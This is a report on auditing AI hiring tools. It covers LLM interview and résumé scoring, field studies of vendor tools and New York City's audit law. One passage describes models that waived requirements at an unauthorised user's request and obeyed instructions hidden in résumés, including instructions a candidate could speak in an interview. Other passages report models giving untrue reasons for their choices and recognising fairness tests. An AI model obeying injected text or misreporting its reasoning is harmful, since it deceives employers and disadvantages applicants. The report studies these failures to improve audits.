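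### New prompts, new rubrics, new models

Changing the wording of a prompt doesn't always matter. Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their hiring instructions in two ways, and the new wording had no effect on the gap between Black and white names when they compared the names on the same applications. The gap had seemed to reverse when the two groups of names were on different applications.

Small changes in a candidate's wording can also change the recommendation. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, had an LLM write interview answers in standard, conversational and concise styles. In an early test on 27 sets of answers that an AI check had classed as equivalent, the scoring system gave different recommendations within four sets. Another method, which classified the evidence instead of scoring it, did so within two. In one of these, it advanced one version of an answer about duplicate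 orders and rejected the other two. No human expert checked that the versions were equivalent, so some may have differed in content.

An employer can write a new rubric in an afternoon, and each one gives the LLM a different task, so a test of one rubric is weak evidence about another. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) points out that interviewers who write new questions each year may not have enough rated answers to train a model, which makes prompting an LLM attractive. An auditor may then also have too few ratings to check the LLM's scores against. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the choice of scale matters too, with LLMs agreeing best with people on a scale from 0 to 5. A vendor whose 300 customers each write five rubrics has 1,500 versions of its tool to test, most with too few candidates for a useful impact ratio.

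The model can also change without the employer doing anything. The vendor may switch to a cheaper or better one, or the model's maker may update the version behind a general product name. In the *Scale Collapse* tests, GPT-5.4-pro rated the sample answer about a conflict with a teammate "Leaning No Hire" on every run, while GPT-5.4-mini rated it "Leaning Hire" on every run. The rankings from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-pro correlated at only 0.31, though that figure is very uncertain because it is based on ten answers. Two of Google's models ranked the answers almost identically (0.94). So some switches will barely affect candidates and others will reorder them, and an employer can't tell which from the product names.

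### An audit of a whole hiring set-up

The most thorough recent test of how these choices interact used résumés rather than interviews. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four openly available models on 210 synthetic résumés for 14 jobs in India, including software engineer, lawyer and surgeon. Each job had a baseline résumé with all the required qualifications, plus 14 variants made by removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones. Each model evaluated every résumé 20 times at temperature zero, for a total of 16,800 evaluations.

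They asked for judgements in six forms: shortlist or reject, a rating from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two candidates, and a ranking of four. The table shows the share of jobs in which a model's average judgement fell after the résumé lost three required qualifications:

| Model | Shortlist or reject | 1 to 5 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 36% | 71% | 93% |
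| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 14% | 71% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79% | 93% | 100% |

Nemotron gave the weaker résumé a lower score for all 14 jobs but shortlisted it less often for only two. Counting jobs this way favours the finest scale, because a one-point drop on a 100-point scale counts as much as a rejection. Still, the practical difference can be large. For a backend engineering job, MiniMax's average score fell from 72 to 59.5, yet it shortlisted every version every time. The checklists were also unreliable, with the models noticing missing requirements between 26% and 87% of the time.

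The same score also corresponded to different shortlisting decisions in different models. The cut-off that best matched a model's own decisions was 53 for MiniMax and 73 for DeepSeek. An employer that switched from MiniMax to DeepSeek and left its cut-off at 53 would advance many people whom DeepSeek would reject.

All four models were more likely to choose the stronger of two candidates when that candidate came second. When the stronger candidate came first, Nemotron and DeepSeek chose correctly less than half the time. Vohra and Ravikiran found the opposite tendency in their five models, which ranked a candidate about a tenth of a place higher for being first in a list of four. This effect was at least comparable to any effect of race they measured in rankings. An auditor should therefore test every order and not assume which position helps.

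Roy and colleagues report little or no bias based on names overall, but their appendix lists 29 significant differences between groups for Nemotron and none for the other three models. An employer that read only the overall finding could choose Nemotron without knowing about these differences.

The researchers also tested whether people could talk the models into breaking the rules. The models complied 65% of the time when a user without authority asked them to waive a requirement and shortlist someone. Explicit rules about who could make exceptions reduced this to 6%, and marking the user's text as separate from the employer's instructions reduced it to about 1%. Without protection, three of the four models frequently obeyed instructions hidden in résumés. A warning and marked text helped with two of them, but Nemotron continued to comply. In an interview, a candidate could say such an instruction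 aloud, and the transcript would pass it to the model.

Synthetic résumés are tidier than real ones, and fifteen experts who reviewed some of the pairs agreed with the intended order in only 80% of their judgements, so some of the models' apparent mistakes may be debatable. But debatable cases cannot explain such large differences between forms of judgement. These differences support the researchers' advice to test the model, prompt, decision rule and job together.

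### Reasons that don't explain the score

An LLM's written reasons for a score are also generated text, so an auditor can't assume they show how the model reached it. If the model writes the score first, the reasons can't have influenced it. If it writes the reasons first, they may influence the score but omit other influences, such as a candidate's unusual turn of phrase.

Some of the reasons that models give for their decisions are untrue. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, found models that acknowledged two candidates were equally qualified and then chose one for "better formatting", although the résumés had similar formatting. In Roy and colleagues' tests, attempts at manipulation reversed 93 decisions, and in all 93 the model's justification had a new problem, such as a missing qualification recorded as met. Only eight of the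 2,098 unchanged decisions had new problems in their justifications. A recruiter who checked only the written reasons could therefore miss a successful manipulation.

Requiring an LLM to support its judgements with quotations made little difference in one study. Alsayed had software check that the quoted words appeared in the candidate's answer. In the final test, 608 of 648 judgements had a verified quotation, but the check reduced the number of recommendations that disagreed with the reference decisions only from nine to eight. AI largely produced those reference decisions too, so a disagreement isn't necessarily an error. An LLM can quote "I asked my manager to step in" accurately and still wrongly treat it as a lack of initiative.

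Auditors can test the stated reason for a score by changing the answer to address it. If the reason given for a low score is that the answer "doesn't describe a result", the auditor can add a result and score the answer again. If the score doesn't change over several runs, the stated reason probably wasn't what lowered it.

### Looking fair by failing to judge

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) tested eight widely used AI platforms for competence as well as bias. The bias test used matched fictitious résumés with different signals of race and gender. The competence test used résumés that didn't fit the job and résumés with manipulated keywords. Several models that had seemed relatively unbiased couldn't distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience.

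Webster calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality". Suppose a tool gives 3 out of 5 to almost everyone who applies for a nursing job, including unqualified applicants. Men and women will have nearly equal average scores, and changing a name will rarely change the result. The tool passes both tests because it barely responds to anything in the application. If the employer then breaks ties by taking whoever applied first, the tool makes the selection look fair but contributes nothing else to it.

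To test competence, an auditor needs cases with a known right answer. Castleman and colleagues built theirs from 186 job advertisements:

1. An LLM divided each advertisement's qualifications into required and preferred ones.
2. It wrote a résumé that met exactly the required ones.
3. It removed one to three of those, or added one to three preferred ones, to make a candidate who was clearly worse or better.
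4. It also reworded the résumé without changing the qualifications and added different signals of race and sex, to make pairs of equal candidates.

A sound tool should choose the better candidate in the unequal pairs and decline to choose in the equal ones. When candidates differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly in 87% to 93% of pairs, GPT-5 in 83% to 90%, and GPT-4o-mini in 50% to 59%. The two figures for each model come from résumés written by two different LLMs. When candidates differed by three qualifications, Claude and GPT-5 were right at least 98% of the time. Newer models may well do better, but the method will still work on them because an auditor can generate new cases from any job advertisement, without the vendor's training data or the employer's hiring records.

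Both kinds of pair are necessary because a model that declines to choose between equal candidates can look neutral even if it also fails to pick clearly better ones. For software engineering jobs, Llama 3.3 70B declined to choose in 96% of the equal pairs, but also in 26% of the pairs in which one candidate was clearly better. The latter figure rose to 57% when the researchers used real people's anonymised résumés.

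To adapt this method to interviews, the shop could take an answer that explains what the angry customer wanted, what the applicant did and how it ended, then remove the ending. If the rubric requires a result, the complete answer should score higher than the shortened one. This tests whether the tool follows the rubric, but not whether the rubric predicts good work.

In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), an LLM rated conversations for conflict resolution and project management, and it agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. But the experts agreed only moderately, even after several rounds of training. An auditor who relies on a single expert's ratings may therefore mistake an ordinary difference of opinion for an error by the tool.

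### Auditing a summary

A summary has no selection rate, so an auditor can change a detail in the transcript that signals the candidate's group and compare the two summaries, as *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) does with résumés. The comparison should cover what each summary leaves out, its tone and its choice of words. To check for omissions, the auditor can list the facts in the transcript and count how many appear in each summary. Tone is harder to score automatically, because a word like "quiet" may be neutral for a programmer but damaging for a salesperson. The auditor should also run each version of the transcript several times, since an LLM can write different summaries of the same text.

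Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, tested whether differences between summaries would change a decision. Working with the Dutch employment agency UWV, they used 70 short requests in English and Dutch, such as whether to approve a loan or make a job offer, and varied the person's age, sex and background. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o first answered yes or no to each full request and then summarised it. A script masked the words that revealed the person's group, and the researchers repeated the question using the summary.

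The direct decisions showed clear bias, generally in favour of women, younger people and African Americans. In the most extreme case, GPT-4o was 19 percentage points more likely to approve a request in Dutch from an African American than from a European American. That figure comes from the ten requests whose answers weren't already near-certain. The summaries produced almost no differences. The one significant result, for age with GPT-3.5 in English, could be due to chance. The summaries' length, sentiment and overlap with the original text were also similar across groups.

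This is encouraging evidence that a model can be biased when it decides and fairly neutral when it summarises, but it shouldn't reassure employers much about interviews. The requests averaged 120 words, so there was little for a summary to leave out, whereas a half-hour interview can run to several thousand words. Only two of the 70 requests concerned job offers, both models are now old, and the requests lacked the accents, hedging and transcription errors of real speech.

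In the most direct test, an auditor shows some recruiters one version of a summary and others the second version, without telling them what differs, and compares how many candidates each group advances. This catches differences in wording that influence people but that software misses. However, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between advancement rates of 45% and 36%, the auditor would need about 460 independent decisions for each version.

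### What an adequate audit would involve

An audit of an LLM interview scorer should begin by recording exactly what is being tested: the model version, the prompt, the rubric, the temperature, the speech-recognition system and the employer's cut-off. A general product name isn't enough to identify the model version. Alsayed recorded a dated version, gpt-5.4-mini-2026-03-17, which lets others check whether a later test used the same model.

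The auditor then scores a varied set of transcripts, perhaps 200, ten times each. In the earlier example of a tool that gives a 3 on 80% of runs and a 4 on the rest, a single score typically differs from the long-run average by 0.4 points, and the average of ten scores by about 0.13. The report should give the share of candidates who would pass the employer's cut-off on some runs but not others. If that share is large, the employer could average several runs or have a person review everyone near the cut-off. At this stage the auditor should also test the tool on pairs of answers in which one is known to be better, because there is little point in testing a tool for bias if it can't recognise a good answer.

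The auditor next runs counterfactual tests, using changed names, reworded answers and recordings of different people reading the same script. At this stage the auditor also compares scores from human and machine transcripts, and should average several runs, as *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026) does. An AI interviewer needs live tests, in which people with different accents answer its questions from the same set of facts.

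If the tool ranks candidates side by side, the auditor should also disguise the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under four names, the models tied the candidates every time and, when asked what the request was for, usually described it as a fairness test. The models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties don't prove that they were hiding a bias. But a test that always produces ties can't detect bias. The researchers solved this by mixing the names with real differences in quality. They also added artificial gaps to the results to check whether their analysis would find them. It recovered a gap of half a place in the ranking almost exactly but couldn't distinguish a tenth of a place from chance, so the audit could have missed a bias that small.

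The auditor should then check selection rates for each job at the actual cut-off, recruiters' decisions, and how well the people hired performed. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* reports an average correlation of 0.24 between interview scores and such outcomes in five organisations, for models trained specifically to score interviews. A correlation of that size explains about 6% of the variation in outcomes, which can still be useful when an employer has many applicants. Performance data take months to arrive, and by then the vendor may have changed the LLM. An employer that has kept old recordings can score them with the new version and compare the results with job performance, but it will have performance data only for the people it hired.

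None of this requires the LLM's internal weights, but it does require much more than the spreadsheet behind a New York City audit:

| Step | Access the auditor needs | Who can give it |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the version | Model version, prompt, rubric, settings and change log | Vendor, employer |
| Repeat runs and test competence | Permission to submit many test transcripts to the employer's own set-up | Vendor or employer |
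| Counterfactual tests | The same, plus the ability to submit audio and see the transcript | Vendor or employer |
| Audit summaries | Full transcripts, summaries and recruiters willing to take part | Employer |
| Check real outcomes | Scores, group data, recruiters' decisions and later performance | Employer |
| Decide when to test again | Notice of changes and permission to rerun old tests | Vendor |

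An auditor who can only submit test candidates can still do repeat runs, competence tests and most counterfactual tests, which need only inputs and outputs. But without the version and change log, she can't say how long her results will remain true.

The final step is to agree on what triggers a new test. Triggers should include a change to the model, speech-recognition system, prompt or rubric, and use of the tool for a new kind of job. A new cut-off requires at least recalculating the selection rates. To detect unannounced changes, the auditor can keep a private set of recordings and run the tool on them every month. If the scores change by more than they normally do between runs, something in the tool has changed.

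New York City requires an audit only once a year. If an employer's tool is audited in January and the vendor replaces its LLM in March, the employer can use the new model for ten months without anyone testing it.

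## Studies of hiring AI used on real applicants

Experiments can show that a tool reacts to an accent or a name, but only records of real hiring show who applies, who gives up, whom the tool rejects and what happens to them afterwards. Few researchers have had such records. The largest study concerns online games, and the one closest to interview scoring has about 1,000 candidates.

### Racial gaps in single jobs

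Bommasani and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, obtained data from pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants on games meant to measure traits such as altruism and planning ability. Applicants play the games before any interview. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in the pymetrics database. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. The researchers treated everyone else as rejected, although they couldn't see employers' final decisions. The data cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

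Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. The researchers also tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the hundreds of tests. Of the 772 positions they could test for adverse impact against Black applicants, 10.6% showed it, and those positions received 26% of all applications from Black candidates. For Asian candidates, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 15% of applications. (Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but the paper's figures are shares of applications.) If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants in those positions at the same rate as the most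 favoured group, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward.

Grouping similar jobs still hid most of the adverse impact. In computing and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, which is a pass, but 17% of the positions had adverse impact. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a similar result from an audit of a public employment service, in which overall parity across about 497,000 records hid gaps by salary and age.

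These gaps appeared even though pymetrics tried to remove group differences from every model it built, which is a good reason to test models again after launch. The researchers had no measure of how well the applicants would have done the job, so they can't say whether any of the gaps were justified.

### Rejected everywhere

Because the data came from one vendor with many clients, Bommasani and colleagues could track applicants across employers. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. If every decision were independent and had the average rejection rate of 42%, those figures would be about 3% and 0.02%.

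One likely cause is that applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, so one bad session counted against them at every employer that used pymetrics. Interview tools usually collect new answers for each employer, but a speech-recognition program that makes errors transcribing a candidate's accent will probably make them in every interview.

Some of the repeated rejection could also reflect ability, since recruiters working independently would often turn down the same weak candidates. The researchers compare their result with an earlier experiment in which 83,000 fictitious applications went to 108 large American companies, and repeated rejection was no more common than chance would produce. This comparison is less persuasive than it looks, because the experiment's designers had made the résumés about equally appealing, so recruiters had little reason to agree on who was weak.

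The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 of the applicants through 495 models. Even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 of them. Under fairly realistic assumptions about where people apply, an applicant would need to submit 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a shared algorithm doesn't necessarily leave more people without work, because once the top candidate takes one job, the next employer hires from those who remain. But the shared algorithm does change who goes without work, which matters if those people come mostly from one group. An audit of a single employer can't detect this because it covers only that employer's applicants.

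### The same interviews, scored by software and by recruiters

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) provides the best field evidence on interview scoring. The researchers advertised three real technology jobs in the United States in 2024 and received 3,296 applications. A commercial tool scored the transcripts of 1,019 recorded interviews. Four professional recruiters, who didn't know about the software, rated the same interviews on the same rubric. The researchers don't name the vendor, but the tool closely matches HireVue's description of its scoring software.

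The software scored women 0.25 standard deviations higher than men. The recruiters scored men 0.11 higher than women, a gap that could be due to chance. The two also disagreed about race, with the software favouring Black, Hispanic and Native American candidates by 0.19 and the recruiters favouring white and Asian candidates by 0.14. This changed who would make a shortlist:

| | All interviewed | Recruiters' top 25% | Software's top 25% | Software's top 10% |
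|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 59% | 63% | 48% | 42% |
| Black, Hispanic or Native American | 32% | 30% | 37% | 42% |

These shares imply an impact ratio of about 0.84 for women on the recruiters' shortlist, which passes the four-fifths rule. On the software's shortlists, the ratio for men is about 0.65 in the top quarter and 0.51 in the top tenth. An employer that replaced its recruiters with this software would shortlist more women but fail the four-fifths rule for men. That doesn't prove the software is unfair to men, because women were less likely to finish the interview and those who did may have been unusually strong candidates.

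A year later, the researchers looked up the candidates on LinkedIn and found about 80% of them. A software score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 7-percentage-point higher chance of having a new job or role. The same increase in a recruiter's rating was associated with a 4-point higher chance, which fell to 1 point when the calculation included both the software scores and the recruiters' ratings. The software predicted better than the recruiters, but it explained only 2% of the variation in who had a new job or role, and its advantage was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

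Getting a new job also does not show that an applicant performs well in it. Other employers may have used the same popular tool or liked the same style of answer. The correlation of 0.24 between interview scores and outcomes at work, covered in an earlier section, is more direct evidence, but it comes from the tools' developers.

The recruiters also had weaknesses that the software didn't share. Their ratings drifted over the day, and they gave so many identical scores that their top tenth and top quarter were the same people. Their ratings of the first answer correlated above 0.8 with their ratings of every later one, compared with about 0.5 for the software. The recruiters' later ratings added almost nothing to the prediction of who found a job, while the software's later ratings improved it. This suggests that the recruiters' ratings weren't so similar just because strong candidates answer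 every question well. There were only four recruiters, so these results may reflect those individuals as much as recruiters in general.

### Candidates who never get a score

Avery and colleagues also randomly varied what applicants had to do next. Of those who only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85% did. Of those invited to a live online interview, 68% took part, but 40% of those invited to a recorded interview completed it. Women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recorded interview, although they were just as likely to click the link. Telling applicants that AI would score the interview lowered completion by only 3 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. The recorded format therefore seems to have put off more people than the AI scoring did.

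In *Better Together* (2025), which also used real job openings, only about a quarter of the applicants invited to a 30-to-40-minute AI interview completed it. New York City's calculation for scored tools counts only people with a score, so it would leave out most of the applicants in both studies.

### An AI interviewer with a human decision-maker

The largest experiment on AI interviewers, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), varied only who asked the questions. Jabarian and Henkel worked with PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 40,103 applications to an AI voice agent, 13,557 to a human recruiter and 13,396 to a choice between the two. In every case, a human recruiter then reviewed the interview and the applicant's standardised test results, and decided whether to make an offer.

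| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| received an offer | 8.7% | 9.7% |
| started the job | 5.6% | 6.6% |
| were still employed after a month | 4.6% | 5.4% |

Most of the improvement in the last row comes from the larger number of offers. Among people who accepted an offer, 60% of the AI group and 57% of the human group were still in the job after a month. Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 version of *Voice AI in Firms* adds that the productivity of the people hired did not decline. The AI interviews probably led to more offers because they were more thorough. Half of them covered at least ten of the firm's 14 topics, compared with a quarter of the interviews done by humans.

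Given the choice, 78% of applicants picked the AI, possibly because it could interview them immediately. Those applicants had lower test scores than the ones who picked a human. A follow-up at the same firm, described in Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, found that offering the choice disadvantaged less experienced applicants. Of the AI's interviews, 5% ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to a machine, and 7% ended because the system failed.

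In a survey, 3.3% of applicants with an AI interviewer said they had felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 6.0% of those with a human. This is encouraging but weak evidence. Only 14% of the people invited to the survey completed it, and the 6.0% represents about 20 people. The question also measured how applicants felt, which may differ from how the firm treated them. (After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG.)

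The AI here produced no score or recommendation, so New York City's law probably wouldn't require an audit of it. If an auditor calculated an impact ratio from the offers anyway, the ratio would reflect the combined effect of the AI's questions, the test and the recruiters' judgement.

Random assignment can separate them. Suppose women had an impact ratio of 0.95 with human interviewers and 0.80 with the AI, with enough applicants to rule out chance. Applicants took the same test and were judged by the same recruiters whether a human or the AI interviewed them, so the change of interviewer must have caused the difference, either through the interview itself or through how recruiters reacted to it. The auditor should also check whether the 7% of interviews that failed were mostly with people who had particular accents.

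### A vendor tests its own model against LLMs

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compared nine general LLMs with Match Score, a model made by Eightfold. Eightfold is the vendor in the *Kistler* lawsuit and employs all four authors. They used about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024, and gave every model the same résumés with names and contact details removed. Accuracy here means the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen successful candidate above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so guessing would give 0.5.

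| Model | Accuracy | Lowest impact ratio, sex | Lowest, race | Lowest, sex and race combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Claude 3.5 v2 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.62 |

The result suggests that a model built for hiring can be both fairer and more accurate than a general one, but several of the company's choices may have helped its product. The study counted candidates as successful if they reached a stage such as an on-site interview or an offer, so accuracy means agreement with employers' decisions. If those employers had seen the Match Score when they decided, the score would have had an advantage over every LLM. The LLMs also worked from one general prompt, with no adjustment for hiring.

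The impact ratios are also hard to compare between models, because the researchers counted candidates who scored exactly at the median as passing. About 68% passed with GPT-4o but only about 54% with Llama 4 Maverick, and a lenient cut-off tends to bring ratios closer to 1. GPT-4o's ratio of 0.77 for race is the ratio for Native American candidates, and every other racial group had a ratio of at least 0.84. The study tested résumés with LLMs that are now old, so its figures don't carry over to current interview tools. Outsiders would need Eightfold's candidate records to check the figures.

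### Human reviewers and human bias

The evidence is mixed on whether recruiters catch a tool's mistakes, as employers often say they will. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which following an algorithm's recommendations led employers to better or less conventional candidates, and other research in which people who used such recommendations discriminated more than people judging alone. They also cite a study of jobs with fewer applicants, in which candidates from the bottom half of the ranking made the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time. So recruiters don't simply follow rankings when they have time to look further.

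Jabarian and Henkel's recruiters also adjusted to the AI. They gave its interviews slightly higher marks than their own, but when making offers they relied less on those marks and more on the language test. This shows some independence, although the AI gave them no advice to resist.

Wilson and Caliskan concluded in a 2025 paper, which Avery and colleagues cite, that biased LLM recommendations limit human agency in résumé screening. The equivalent test for interviews would give some recruiters scores with a known bias and others no scores, then compare whom they advance. *Better Together* used a suitable design, since only some recruiters saw the AI's interview report, but it was meant to measure the report's usefulness.

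Removing the software wouldn't remove the bias. In the experiment with 83,000 fictitious applications, employers discriminated against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions, according to Bommasani and colleagues. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 10.6% of pymetrics positions, because the fictitious applicants were equally qualified and the real ones may not have been. To find out whether a tool is an improvement, an employer would need to have people score the same interviews, as Avery and colleagues did. New York City's audit doesn't include this comparison, so it can't show an employer with a poor impact ratio whether going back to recruiters would help.

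### Why outsiders rarely get the data

A vendor has little to gain by opening its records. Researchers may find adverse impact that the vendor's own pooled figures didn't show, and rejected applicants can then cite the findings in court. The vendor also may not be free to share the records. Workday's customers, for example, own the applicant records that the plaintiffs in *Mobley* wanted. Pymetrics was unusual in handing over its data under an agreement that gave it no veto over the results. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their paper will discourage other vendors from doing the same, or from asking applicants their race. They want legislators to consider giving researchers a right of access, like the one they have under EU law to data from the largest online platforms.

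Avery and colleagues became a customer of the vendor, which let them test its software without anyone else's applicant records. They advertised the jobs, asked applicants for their sex and race, and had the vendor's standard software score the interviews. An auditor could do the same with most tools on the market, but the vendor would still control the model, and each audit would need real vacancies and enough applicants willing to finish the interview. After about two months of advertising, Avery and colleagues had 1,019 interviews for three kinds of job, too few to examine most combinations of sex and race within each kind.

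## What happened when outsiders audited hiring tools

Most outside audits of hiring tools have happened because a vendor invited an auditor or because New York City's law required an employer to hire one. HireVue and pymetrics, a vendor of hiring games, both invited auditors in 2020, on very different terms.

### HireVue's audit and the end of facial analysis

HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's consultancy. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers HireVue's pre-built assessments for early-career and campus hires. According to *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, an analysis by the American think tank Brookings, ORCAA examined the documentation of one assessment and discussed improvements with HireVue's staff and outside stakeholders. ORCAA did not analyse HireVue's data or test its models.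 An auditor who works this way can notice a missing test, but would probably repeat a vendor's calculation error, such as an impact ratio of 0.75 reported as 0.85.

In January 2021 HireVue (2021) announced ORCAA's conclusion that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". HireVue's blog post *Industry leadership* adds that ORCAA "did not find any operational risks" for clients. HireVue clarified that this was not a comprehensive audit of its algorithms, as Maurer reported at the time, though both quotations sound like a verdict on its products in general. Brookings says that HireVue misrepresented the audit in its press release and put the report behind a non-disclosure agreement.

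The audit doesn't seem a plausible cause of HireVue's decision to end facial analysis. HireVue announced the decision on the same day, but it had already stopped scoring faces in new assessments in early 2020, months before ORCAA reported. Public pressure and a weak business case both seem plausible causes. EPIC (2021) links the decision to its own complaint to the Federal Trade Commission a year before the announcement, and HireVue's chief data scientist told Maurer that facial movements mostly added nothing to what candidates said.

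HireVue also commissioned a review from Richard Landers, an industrial-organisational psychologist (Landers Workforce Science, *HireVue IO Psychology Audit Executive Summary*, 2021). His profession matters because a computer scientist can check a model's code without being able to judge whether its scores measure anything relevant to a job.

### The code audit of pymetrics

The computer scientists from Northeastern University who audited pymetrics admitted exactly this limit. In the summer of 2020 Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, examined five questions:

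- whether the code correctly applied the four-fifths rule to each new model
- whether the models used race or sex as inputs
- whether a client could get a biased model past the test by supplying manipulated data
- whether staff procedures would catch mistakes and sabotage
- whether the way pymetrics prepared its data could make the test misleading

Pymetrics gave its auditors its source code, internal manuals and the working files from seven client projects, including the full data for one. The auditors didn't tell the company what tests they would run. They manipulated the data that clients supply on their current employees, as a dishonest client might, and never got a biased model past the checks. But they found that no software control stopped a pymetrics data scientist from putting an untested model into use. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second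 reviewer, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university, and the auditors received all the money before they delivered their findings. The company had 30 days to fix any problem before the auditors could publish it, but it could not block publication. The contract and budget are public. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, though Wilson and colleagues state that those four did not alter the audit's methods or results.

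The auditors agreed in advance not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or test combinations of race and sex. They didn't assess whether the games measure ability, and pymetrics itself drew the random sample of projects they inspected. The most important omission turned out to be the company's yearly checks on models already in use. The Stanford-led study of pymetrics data from 2018 to 2022 later found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions it could test.

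Both results can be right. Pymetrics tested each model before launch on a set of past players, typically more than 10,000, that it had balanced by race and sex. The applicants for a particular job were a different group, and the Stanford-led team also used a different cut-off. The independent auditors had access to the source code and answered a narrow question correctly, but an employer that took their answer to mean "no adverse impact" would have been wrong about some of its jobs.

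### How many New York employers published audits

New York City began requiring independent audits of covered tools in July 2023. That autumn, for *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers for audit results. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a keen applicant might. The researchers checked what the students found and wrote to the employers, and ended up with 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about the software. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

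The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses. The students also didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

A longer search found more audits, but still very few for a city with many thousands of employers. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for hundreds of hours for *Auditing the Audits* and had collected 44 reports by November 2024. The reports came from 31 employers and vendors and contained 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had published an audit.

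### Why a missing audit proves so little

An employer with no published audit may be breaking the law, may not use a covered tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the legal definition. Outsiders can't check that decision because they don't know how much weight the employer gives the tool's output. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which nobody outside the company can tell whether it has complied.

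If 5 out of 100 employers publish an audit and only those 5 use a covered tool, all 100 are obeying the law. But if 50 employers use one, 45 of them, or 90%, are failing to publish an audit as required.

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two others supplied audits that the students had missed, and one said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs to comply. Some companies published a legally mistaken reason for being exempt. They told applicants that they don't rely "solely" on the software, but the law also covers a tool whose output outweighs every other criterion. Another employer published an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

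Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it, so at least some of the missing audits exist. If those clients kept using the tool, they broke the law, but they may have had a financial reason not to post the audit. A penalty was unlikely, and Wright and colleagues put the maximum at $547,500 a year (365 days at $1,500). A published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants win a lawsuit that would cost the client much more.

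### What the published audits contain

In the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But in a companion study by the same researchers, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the search began. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that employers publish good results more readily than bad ones.

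Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. This is closer than it looks to the finding that 9 of 386 ratios were low, because a full audit contains up to 23 ratios. If low ratios occurred at that rate and were scattered at random, about 42% of audits with 23 ratios would contain at least one.

That 53% is also the best evidence that the law achieved something. Dozens of audits with unflattering figures are now public, and hardly any such figures were available before. But nobody has shown that the audits reduced discrimination. All the low ratios were for race, either alone or combined with sex.

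Many of the audits are poor, as Gerchick and colleagues document:

| Problem | How common |
|---|---|
| Race or sex missing for some applicants | 83% of audits |
| No date for the tool's first use, which the law requires | 86% of audits |
| Type of job not identifiable | 62% of audits |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% of audits |
| Test data instead of records of real candidates | 16% of reports |

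A ratio above 1 should be impossible under the city's formula, so some auditors evidently did not use the group with the highest rate as the comparison group. That can be sensible if the top group has only a few people, but it makes audits hard to compare.

The flaws in the test data are harder to excuse. One audit generated candidates' scores with a random-number function, so it tested that function rather than the hiring tool. Another used test data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate.

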